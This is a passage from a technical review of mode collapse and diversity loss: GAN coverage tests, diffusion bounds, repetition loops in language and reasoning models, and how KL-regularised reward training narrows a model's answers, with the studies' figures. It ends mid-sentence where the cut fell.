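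In Lin and colleagues' test, a small Wasserstein GAN covered only 314 of the 1,000 modes, and 966 with four-image packing. This shows that adopting the Wasserstein loss alone is not enough to prevent missing modes. It doesn't directly refute the claim that collapse is impossible, because that claim assumes a fully trained critic, and Lin and colleagues updated the generator twice for every critic update.

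### Estimating variety from duplicates

Ordinary photographs have no known list of modes to check a generator against, so Metz and colleagues tested how closely generators could reproduce real training images. For each image, they searched for the random input that made each generator's output most similar to it. Among four versions of a GAN, the standard one gave the closest match for under 1% of the images and the version with ten unrolling steps for 61%, although their samples looked similar in quality.

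*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses the birthday paradox to estimate the number of distinct outputs. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half, even with 365 possible days. Duplicates become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of equally likely possibilities, so duplicates in batches of $s$ images suggest about $s^2$ distinct outputs. For each of several batches, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs and a person checks them for near-duplicates.

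A standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs generated faces in batches of about 400, and at least half of the batches contained a duplicate. This suggests that it could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than were in the training set. ALI needed batches of 1,000 for duplicates to be as common, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not match the nearest training photographs, so the GANs were not simply reproducing their data. Another GAN, trained on small photographs in ten categories, needed batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars. That implies about 2,500 distinct cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

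The test is closely related to collision probability, $C$. For large batches, the chance of at least one duplicate is roughly $1 - e^{-s^2 C/2}$, so the test estimates the effective number of outputs, $1/C$. A more exact calculation for batches of 400 gives about 115,000. The test also shares the weaknesses of collision probability. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and divided the rest evenly among millions of others, batches of 20 would often contain duplicates. Arora and Zhang regard such unevenness as a failure in itself. The test does not show which faces are missing, since 100,000 faces could include a few of every type of person or many of only a few types.

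They also found that the estimated number of faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits an earlier theoretical result that a generator with a limited number of outputs can come close to the optimum if the discriminator is too small to detect the repetition. The pattern was less regular when Lin and colleagues tested batches of 1,024 faces. As the discriminator grew, the estimated chance of a duplicate fell from 100% to 42%, rose to 86%, then fell to 65%. With two-image packing, the estimated chance was lower at every size, between 0 and 33%.

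### Divergence or training dynamics

A common explanation for missing modes is the divergence that GANs minimise. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) pointed out that, when a model cannot fit all the data, minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves more like minimising KL(model‖data), which penalises omissions only lightly. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) extends the argument to the loss used in practice. The original generator loss gives almost no gradient when the discriminator confidently rejects an image, so researchers usually train the generator to maximise $\ln D(G(z))$ instead. According to the survey, KL(model‖data) dominates this loss and leads the generator to produce a single mode.

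The explanation is right that the penalty for omitting modes is small. If a model leaves out one of 1,000 equally common modes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from zero to only about 0.00035, while KL(data‖model) becomes infinite. But a small penalty still gives the generator no reason to omit modes it could produce.

Goodfellow objected that GANs built to minimise KL(data‖model) also omit modes, and concluded that the training procedure was at fault. His evidence came from models in *f-GAN* (2016), which derived GAN objectives for a family of divergences. An f-GAN minimises its intended divergence only if the discriminator is optimal, so these models may never have minimised KL(data‖model). A defender of the divergence explanation could fairly raise this point, but attributing the missing modes to an imperfect discriminator largely concedes Goodfellow's conclusion. *Many Paths to Equilibrium*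 (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) adds that GANs can learn distributions in cases where the divergence view predicts failure.

The ring experiment is more direct evidence that training dynamics cause missing modes. Unrolling kept the underlying game the same and changed only how the generator's update accounted for the discriminator's later updates. This was enough to make the generator cover all the modes instead of cycling among them. Packing is harder to interpret because it also changes the divergence, which compares sets of images instead of single images.

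A weak discriminator can leave a narrow generator close to the optimum even if training is stable, so training dynamics are probably not the whole cause. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines mode collapse as the generator covering only a few modes "while still fooling a weak discriminator". The separate dispute over KL direction in language models concerns reward training, which doesn't involve a game between two networks.

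### Diffusion models

The GAN experiments above date from 2016 to 2019. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most general-purpose image generation, including text-to-image systems. GANs remain useful where speed matters because they produce an image in one pass. Some developers also use discriminators to train faster versions of diffusion models.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers have added to real images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Every training image contributes directly to the loss, so if the model handles lizards badly, the lizard pictures continue to produce a correction. Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, gives a bound that makes this more precise:

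$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model}) \le L - L^* + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{fully noised data} \,\|\, \text{pure noise})$$

Here $L$ is the model's training loss on the full data distribution and $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The last term is small if the process adds enough noise. A diffusion model with a loss close to $L^*$ therefore can't have dropped a common mode.

Underproducing a rare mode adds less to the KL divergence than underproducing a common one. If one training image in 1,000 shows a lizard but only one generated image in 10,000 does, the KL divergence is only about 0.0014. Many text-to-image systems also use guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Strong guidance makes the images for a prompt more alike, even if the trained model could produce more variety, much as a low temperature makes generated text less varied.

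## Repetition loops within a single text

A low temperature makes a model's separate answers more alike and can also make the model repeat itself within a single answer. Readers can see this repetition in one text, without comparing several answers.

Texts can loop and still differ from one another. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations. One answer was mostly correct up to number 47, then gave "Volans" for all 41 remaining entries. After the researchers switched off three of the model's neurons, four answers still looped, but on different constellations. In the same way, a thousand stories could each have a different plot and get stuck repeating a different sentence. The lighthouse stories are the reverse case, since they are nearly the same but none repeats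 a line.

### How a loop starts and why it continues

Decoding is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which is the limit of lowering the temperature to zero. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total probability. Both look for a highly probable text instead of drawing a typical one, and this can produce a loop as follows:

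1. The model writes a sentence made of probable words.
2. At the end of the sentence, its opening word is again a probable continuation. Greedy decoding picks that word if it is even slightly ahead of the others.
3. The text now contains an earlier passage that began the same way, which makes each word of that passage more probable than it was the first time.
4. Each further copy raises the probability again. Once it is close to 1, even random sampling rarely escapes.

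Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement by repeating thousands of sentences up to 100 times and tracking the probability of each token. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy made more than 90% of the tokens more probable, even in sentences of randomly chosen words. The probability kept rising with the number of copies until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, the kind that greedy decoding produces. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, and the rate in the Wikipedia text used in the study was 0.02%.

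### Why a model with a broad distribution can loop

Suppose a base model has just finished a sentence. It gives a probability of 0.10 to the word that would start the same sentence again, and 0.01 to each of 90 other words. This distribution is broad, with an entropy of about 4.4 nats, the same as 79 equally likely words. Greedy decoding still starts the repeat every time, because it always picks the most probable word. Sampling starts it 10% of the time at temperature 1, 53% at temperature 0.5, and 99.9% at temperature 0.2.

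In the classic study of these loops, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 base model, continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. Only the decoding method changed between the machine-written rows below. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others, so a higher value means less variety across texts. Perplexity here measures how predictable the finished text is to GPT-2 Large itself, and a low value means very predictable text.

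| Source of text | Texts ending in a loop | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 0.31 | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 13.1 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 0.28 | 22.7 |

The model that looped in almost three quarters of its texts under greedy decoding looped less often than people when it sampled from its full distribution. The third and fourth rows also show that looping can change without a change in how much texts overlap with one another. The overlap within each set is the same, but one set loops three times as often.

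A loop under greedy decoding is not evidence of diversity loss. Greedy decoding normally returns the same text on every run, whatever the model, so its output doesn't show which other answers the model could give. This matters for the later dispute over text-davinci-002, where a rerun of the original prompts on a base model also produced loops.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. At each step it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities and draws one token at random. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04 and a $p$ of 0.95, it discards the last token. The random draw prevents most loops, and sampling from all tokens prevented them just as well. Discarding the least likely tokens solves a different problem, the incoherent text that results when a model occasionally picks one of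 thousands of very unlikely words. If $p$ is too low, the method approaches greedy decoding and the loops return.

A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that the text already contains. It cannot distinguish a loop from necessary repetition. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong penalty of 1.30 on one Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts to write a program ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. The model had already used the correct command, so it began inventing alternatives. Its refusals also changed, to phrases such as "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 reduced some loops and left the code intact.

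### Early attempts to train loops away

Sampling and penalties leave the trained model unchanged. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the model's probabilities were themselves wrong, and added a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ln\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of unwanted tokens and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. An unwanted token adds 0.01 to the loss if its probability is 0.01, but 2.3 if its probability is 0.9. One version of the loss treats all earlier tokens as unwanted, except the correct next token. Another lets the model write a continuation and penalises the token sequences it repeats.

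With ordinary training, 44% of four-word sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The two versions together cut this to 5.8% with greedy decoding and 1.3% with beam search. Perplexity on human text rose from 25.6 to 26.7, so the model predicted text almost as well as before.

Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificial texts in which one sentence repeats over and over. With their loss, the model learns to make each copy less probable than the last by a fixed factor, which reverses the self-reinforcement. The model can still repeat names and set phrases, whereas unlikelihood training on all earlier words discourages this.

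These earlier results concern small models continuing web pages or Wikipedia articles. Later instruction-tuned models looped much less, but the problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Looping in reasoning models

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested nine open models on problems from a US school mathematics competition. All of them looped at low temperatures, and they looped less often as the temperature rose. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) introduced LoopBench, which contains 700 puzzles and long calculations chosen because they provoke loops. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (Liquid AI, July 2026) measured loops on reasoning-heavy prompts.

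| Model | Task | Temperature | Answers that loop | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Competition maths | Low | 76% | Pipis and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | Competition maths | Low | 37% | Pipis and colleagues |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Competition maths | 0 | 30% | Pipis and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B, its teacher | Competition maths | 0 | 4% | Pipis and colleagues |
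| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | LoopBench | 0.6 | 62% | Duan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | LoopBench | 0.6 | 31% | Duan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | LoopBench | Default | 5% | Duan and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | Factual lists | 0.7 | 20% | Lazaridis and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning prompts | 0 | 23% | Liquid AI |

Rates from different studies are not directly comparable because the tasks and the definitions of a loop differ. Pipis and colleagues required the same run of 30 tokens to appear at least 20 times, while Liquid AI required four copies covering at least 60 characters. Lazaridis and colleagues ran Liquid AI's detector and their own on the same 400 answers from Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI's flagged 181 answers, and theirs flagged 74.

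In the two larger studies, Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models in a family loop more, whereas Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping. The kind of loop may explain part of the difference. Duan and colleagues distinguish number loops, which repeat digits without end, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. In their results, statement loops became less common as size increased within a family, falling from 10% in Qwen3-8B to 4% in Qwen3-32B, while number loops rose from 19% to 26%. Base and instruction-tuned models produced number loops about as often as reasoning models did, but produced statement loops in under 3% of answers.

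Although post-training often reduces variety across answers, some stages of it can greatly reduce looping. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that one small model's looping rate was 15.7% after mid-training, 15.0% after SFT, 4.3% after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and 0.36% after RLVR.

Liquid AI later trained models specifically to avoid loops. A program finds the token that starts the first repeat, and training makes the model prefer up to 20 alternatives at that one position. The most common loop-starting tokens included "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". The training cut the rate of looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one model and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026) describes applying the method to all six models in an Arabic-centred family, from 0.9 billion to 375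 billion parameters.

Lazaridis and colleagues tested the same recipe on Qwen3.5-4B. It removed all 181 loops, but 113 of the answers that had looped still ran to the length limit without finishing. A longer training run brought some loops back and damaged the model's other abilities. The recipe produced far less training data for a Gemma 4 model, and it brought no net improvement there.

### Rival explanations

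Researchers have attributed repetition loops to the decoding method, the training objective, the training data and the model's internal copying mechanisms. These explanations can all be true, because they concern different stages of training and text generation.

Decoding is one explanation for these loops, since the same model can loop constantly or almost never depending only on how it is decoded. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text is never the most probable text, and searching for the most probable text will fail even with a better model. But decoding can't be the whole cause. Unlikelihood training nearly eliminated loops under beam search, and some reasoning models loop even without greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues still found number loops at temperature 1.

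**The likelihood objective.** Welleck and colleagues pointed out that maximum likelihood does not specifically train the top-ranked token, which greedy decoding depends on, and never trains the model on its own continuations. Their remedy, a loss that penalises repeats, worked, but such a loss would probably reduce repetition whatever its cause. A model that learned the data perfectly would, when sampled, repeat itself only as often as people do, so the objective does harm only when learning is imperfect.

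Pipis and colleagues explain how imperfect learning could cause repetition loops. Suppose a teacher model makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to imitate, but the right next step is one of $n$ options that the student cannot tell apart. A student trained by maximum likelihood therefore divides the 70% evenly among them. With $n = 5$, each option gets 14%, less than the 30% for going back, so greedy decoding goes back every time.

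They tested this by training a small transformer to navigate graphs with five paths, one of which led to the goal. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, worse than the 20% expected from guessing. In a second version, the training examples took each of the five paths equally often. The model learned nearly equal probabilities, but the small differences between them persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same paths. It succeeded 44% of the time with greedy decoding and about 99% of the time at higher temperatures, so this model had a broad distribution and looped only because of how it was decoded.

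The link to real reasoning models is weaker, because it rests partly on individual examples. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a loop on a mathematics problem, but its teacher made progress when it continued from the text just before the loop. More broadly, students loop much more often than their teachers, which also fits the explanation, since a student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would not.

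**Repetitive training data.** Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, split each of five datasets into six parts by how often word pairs recur within a text, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition more than tenfold. Because the parts may also have differed in subject and style, the researchers ran a second test on whole datasets. They randomly hid repeated words from the model during training, which substantially reduced repetition in its output. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on instruction data with little repetition cut the share of repeated word pairs in its output from 48% to 15%, while more repetitive instruction data raised it to 54%.

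Li and colleagues argue that the other training remedies work because they too penalise repetition in the data. Repetition in the data doesn't by itself explain why models amplify it, but a result from Pipis and colleagues suggests how a little in the data could lead to much more in the output. They made one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. This hardly changed the model's behaviour early in a text, but once the model had repeated itself a few times, the probability of another repeat rose towards 1. Few texts repeat themselves many times, and those that do tend to keep repeating.

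Many language models contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these heads as central to learning from examples in a prompt, and output repetition as an uncontrolled form of the same process. It also describes "repetition neurons", some of which detect a repeat while others help to continue it.

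Experiments that disable these parts show that the parts contribute to loops, but not that any one of them is the cause. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that disabling the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition, but disabling more made it rise again. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that repetition neurons and induction heads were in similar layers in one model, but not clearly in two others.

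Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the effect of a single neuron in the smallest Gemma 4 model, which removed all 13 loops on the prompts they had used to choose the neuron. On new prompts and random seeds, loops fell only from 6 to 4 out of 96. Across four models, their best edits cut loops from 46 to 12 out of 384, but for one of the models, random edits of the same size did about as well. When the two larger edited models had room for longer answers, they often corrected themselves endlessly instead of repeating the exact same text. One generated thousands of tokens questioning the title of a single television episode, which it had apparently not learned.

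## Why reward training concentrates a model's answers

Reward training can make separate answers to the same prompt more alike even when it almost eliminates repetition loops. It nearly eliminated such loops in Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model. The answers may become more alike because a narrow distribution scores best on the training objective, in which case even perfect training would produce one. Alternatively, a broader distribution may score best, but training fails to reach it. Papers that identify different causes often make different assumptions about the rewards.

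### The distribution that the objective favours

For a single prompt, reward training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

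$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, produces a distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training cannot change $\beta \ln Z$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference" because it multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

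$Z$ cancels out when comparing two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, a ratio of 4:1. If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at 4:1 for every value of $\beta$, so weakening the penalty doesn't make B more likely.

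If B earns 0.1 more than A and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds of B over A are multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4, so B goes from a quarter as likely as A to about 1.8 times as likely. The two answers would be equally likely at a $\beta$ of $0.1/\ln 4$, about 0.07. The optimum favours B, which has the higher reward, when $\beta$ is below that value, and A, which was already more common, when it is above.

### Why common settings give a narrow optimum

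*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratios to argue that losing diversity is often a correct solution to the problem developers set. The paper calls an optimum multimodal if it gives all high-reward answers a high probability, and shows that the optimum under common settings fails this test for two reasons.

Small differences in reward have very large effects when $\beta$ is small. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about $10^{43}$. When all correct answers earn the same reward, as is standard in RLVR, a correct answer that was rare in the reference policy remains rare compared with the common ones.

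The 2026 conference version of the paper extends the conclusion to both directions of KL. If the penalty is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ instead, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so the 4:1 ratio survives here too. With unequal rewards, the direction affects how severe the concentration is. The table applies both formulas to the example in which B earns 0.1 more than A.

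| $\beta$ | Factor on B's odds, usual penalty | Probability left for A, penalty KL(π‖π_ref) | Probability left for A, penalty KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | about $10^{43}$ | about $10^{-43}$ | 0.008 |

Both columns approach zero as the penalty weakens, but A all but vanishes under the usual penalty and keeps almost 1% under the other.

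*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for $\pi^*$ to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy can produce. This condition holds even if an answer's probability is $10^{-43}$, which is too low for anyone ever to see it.

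Whether the equal-reward result counts as collapse also depends on the definition. At the optimum, the correct answers are exactly as varied as they were in the reference policy, and only the wrong answers have lost probability. Studies of post-training usually compare a model with its base model, and by that standard the correct answers have lost no variety. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires every good answer to be common.

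### The dispute over KL direction

Several papers instead attribute this to "reverse" KL, the divergence with the model as its first argument. The direction matters both in the penalty, which measures the model's distance from the reference policy, and in the rewritten objective, which measures its distance from $\pi^*$. The two are easy to confuse. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reversing the penalty changes the optimum but does not, in general, make training equivalent to minimising a divergence with a fixed target as its first argument.

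*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Li, Li and colleagues argue that GRPO implicitly minimises reverse KL and therefore reinforces the first good solution it finds. In their derivation, the target distribution is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of an entropy bonus. GRPO has no such bonus, so they let $\alpha$ go to zero, and the target shrinks to the single answer with the highest reward.

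This step weakens the case against reverse KL. If the target is a single answer, a model that matches it perfectly gives only that answer, whichever direction of KL it minimises. The derivation also assumes that one answer has the highest reward. This assumption fits a search for the shortest route, but not a checker that gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If ten answers tie, the same limit spreads the probability evenly over all ten. The paper's alternative training method raised solution quality on a set of optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%, but it changed the target as well as the loss, so the result doesn't show that KL direction alone caused the gain.

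Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make a stronger case that the direction of the KL divergence matters. They accept the same $\pi^*$ as GX-Chen and colleagues but consider it diverse enough. With binary rewards and a $\beta$ close to zero, it is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. They argue that training fails to reach this target because reverse KL penalises omissions only lightly. In the 4:1 example with equal rewards, dropping B adds only 0.22 to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ becomes infinite.

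Both directions have the same minimum, so this argument applies only if the model does not match the target exactly. It is therefore compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result, which concerns the optimum and not the training leading up to it.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested their claim on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. They used about 10,000 problems, kept 200 for testing, and varied the divergence while holding the target fixed. Training with a divergence close to KL(target‖model) gave the highest pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, while training with one close to KL(model‖target) gave better pass@1. Because the target stayed the same, these results are good evidence that the direction of the divergence matters in practice.

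Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a penalty with the model first worked better on mathematics, probably because the other direction kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the other direction worked better, but its penalty tied the model to a distribution derived from the model's current policy, not to a fixed reference. Both papers ranked the directions by task performance, so their results do not establish which direction preserves more variety.

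The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the "mode-seeking" behaviour of reverse KL with preserving a model's earlier knowledge. Reward training can move one mode towards the target without disturbing the others, whereas supervised fine-tuning takes probability from old modes to cover new ones. We therefore can't reliably predict what a model will lose from the label "mode-seeking".

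### When raters prefer typical text

So far, equally good answers have earned equal rewards. Human raters may not score them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. Their model of the reward is

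$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that does not affect the comparison between answers. In this formula $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and the base model's log-probability stands in for typicality. Substituting the reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that the change is built into the trained model. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the power is 4, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.00. The effective number of answers, calculated from collision probability, falls from 3.3 to 1.7. A rater who only slightly prefers the most familiar coffee joke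 could produce a model that tells it nearly every time.

To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A one-standard-deviation advantage in log-probability raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for differences in correctness, $\alpha$ was 0.46 to 0.49.

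They also ran a broader test with five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because the test did not hold quality constant and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

The HelpSteer result shows that raters favour probable text among equally correct answers, but it doesn't show that they favour it because it is typical. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect real quality.

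The estimate of 0.57 also has to be converted before it can go into the formula for the optimum, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For answers of 200 tokens, dividing by 200 gives about 0.003. The power is then about 1.06 when $\beta$ is 0.05, and 3.9 when $\beta$ is 0.001. The bias can therefore narrow a model's answers strongly, but how much depends on the length of the answers, the scale of the reward and the strength of the penalty.

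### How training can narrow a model beyond its optimum

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no human raters. With a KL penalty, equal rewards for correct answers preserve their relative proportions at the optimum. Some developers omit the penalty, and then a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different ones. In both cases, narrowing among correct answers needs another explanation.

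GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, and most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. If the base model had produced 1 four times as often as 2, the optimum would have kept that ratio rather than producing 1 every time. A run that settled on 2 would have ended up with the number that the optimum makes less likely. The paper's own formula therefore does not fully explain the loss of variety.

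Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They consider a model that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no sampling noise. The ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes as

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

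where $a_i$, the advantage, is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger $p$ and so gains faster. This makes it more common still, which speeds up its gain relative to the other.

For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another 0.1, and a single wrong answer 0.5. Solving the equation with rewards of 1 and 0 shows how the ratio between the correct answers changes as accuracy rises:

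| Accuracy | Ratio between the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4:1 |
| 90% | About 10:1 |
| 99% | About 30:1 |

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a more limited claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero. A KL penalty changes the objective and restores an optimum at 4:1, although Sinha and colleagues say their result holds regardless of KL regularisation. The extra factor of $p$ comes from ordinary gradient ascent. Natural-gradient methods, which scale each step by how much it changes the distribution, would remove it and keep the ratio constant.

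Sampling noise can also make equally likely answers drift apart in probability. If a model gives two correct answers a probability of 0.5 each, only about 20% of groups of 16 samples split evenly, so most updates are based on more samples of one answer than the other. The next group comes from the slightly altered model, and these random differences can accumulate. Rare answers are more vulnerable because training cannot directly reinforce an answer that the model did not sample. An answer with a probability of 0.05 is absent from 44% of groups of 16, and one with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 85%.

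Entropy falls during RLVR partly because of the same process. A 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues, as summarised by GX-Chen and colleagues, found that entropy falls when the tokens that earn high advantages are mostly already probable. If a token's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and its only alternative drops from 0.2 to 0.1, entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Reinforcing the rarer token from the same starting point until the split is 0.7 to 0.3 would raise entropy to 0.61. Part of the fall may come simply from the model making fewer mistakes, so lower entropy alone does not show that correct solutions have disappeared.

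### Evidence from repeated attempts

A trained model can beat its base model on pass@1 but fall behind it at higher $k$. Suppose the base model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads on pass@1 by 0.6 to 0.3, but the base model overtakes it at three attempts, with a pass@3 of 0.66 against 0.6.

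Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether reinforcement learning gives language models reasoning ability beyond that of the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues cite their paper and several later studies as finding that base models can already produce the solutions if they get enough attempts, and that trained models often benefit less from extra attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise say that pass@k often falls while pass@1 improves.

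A fall in pass@k below the base model's level cannot be a property of the KL-regularised optimum on the problems used in training. With binary rewards, if the reference policy solves a problem with probability $P$, the optimum solves it with probability

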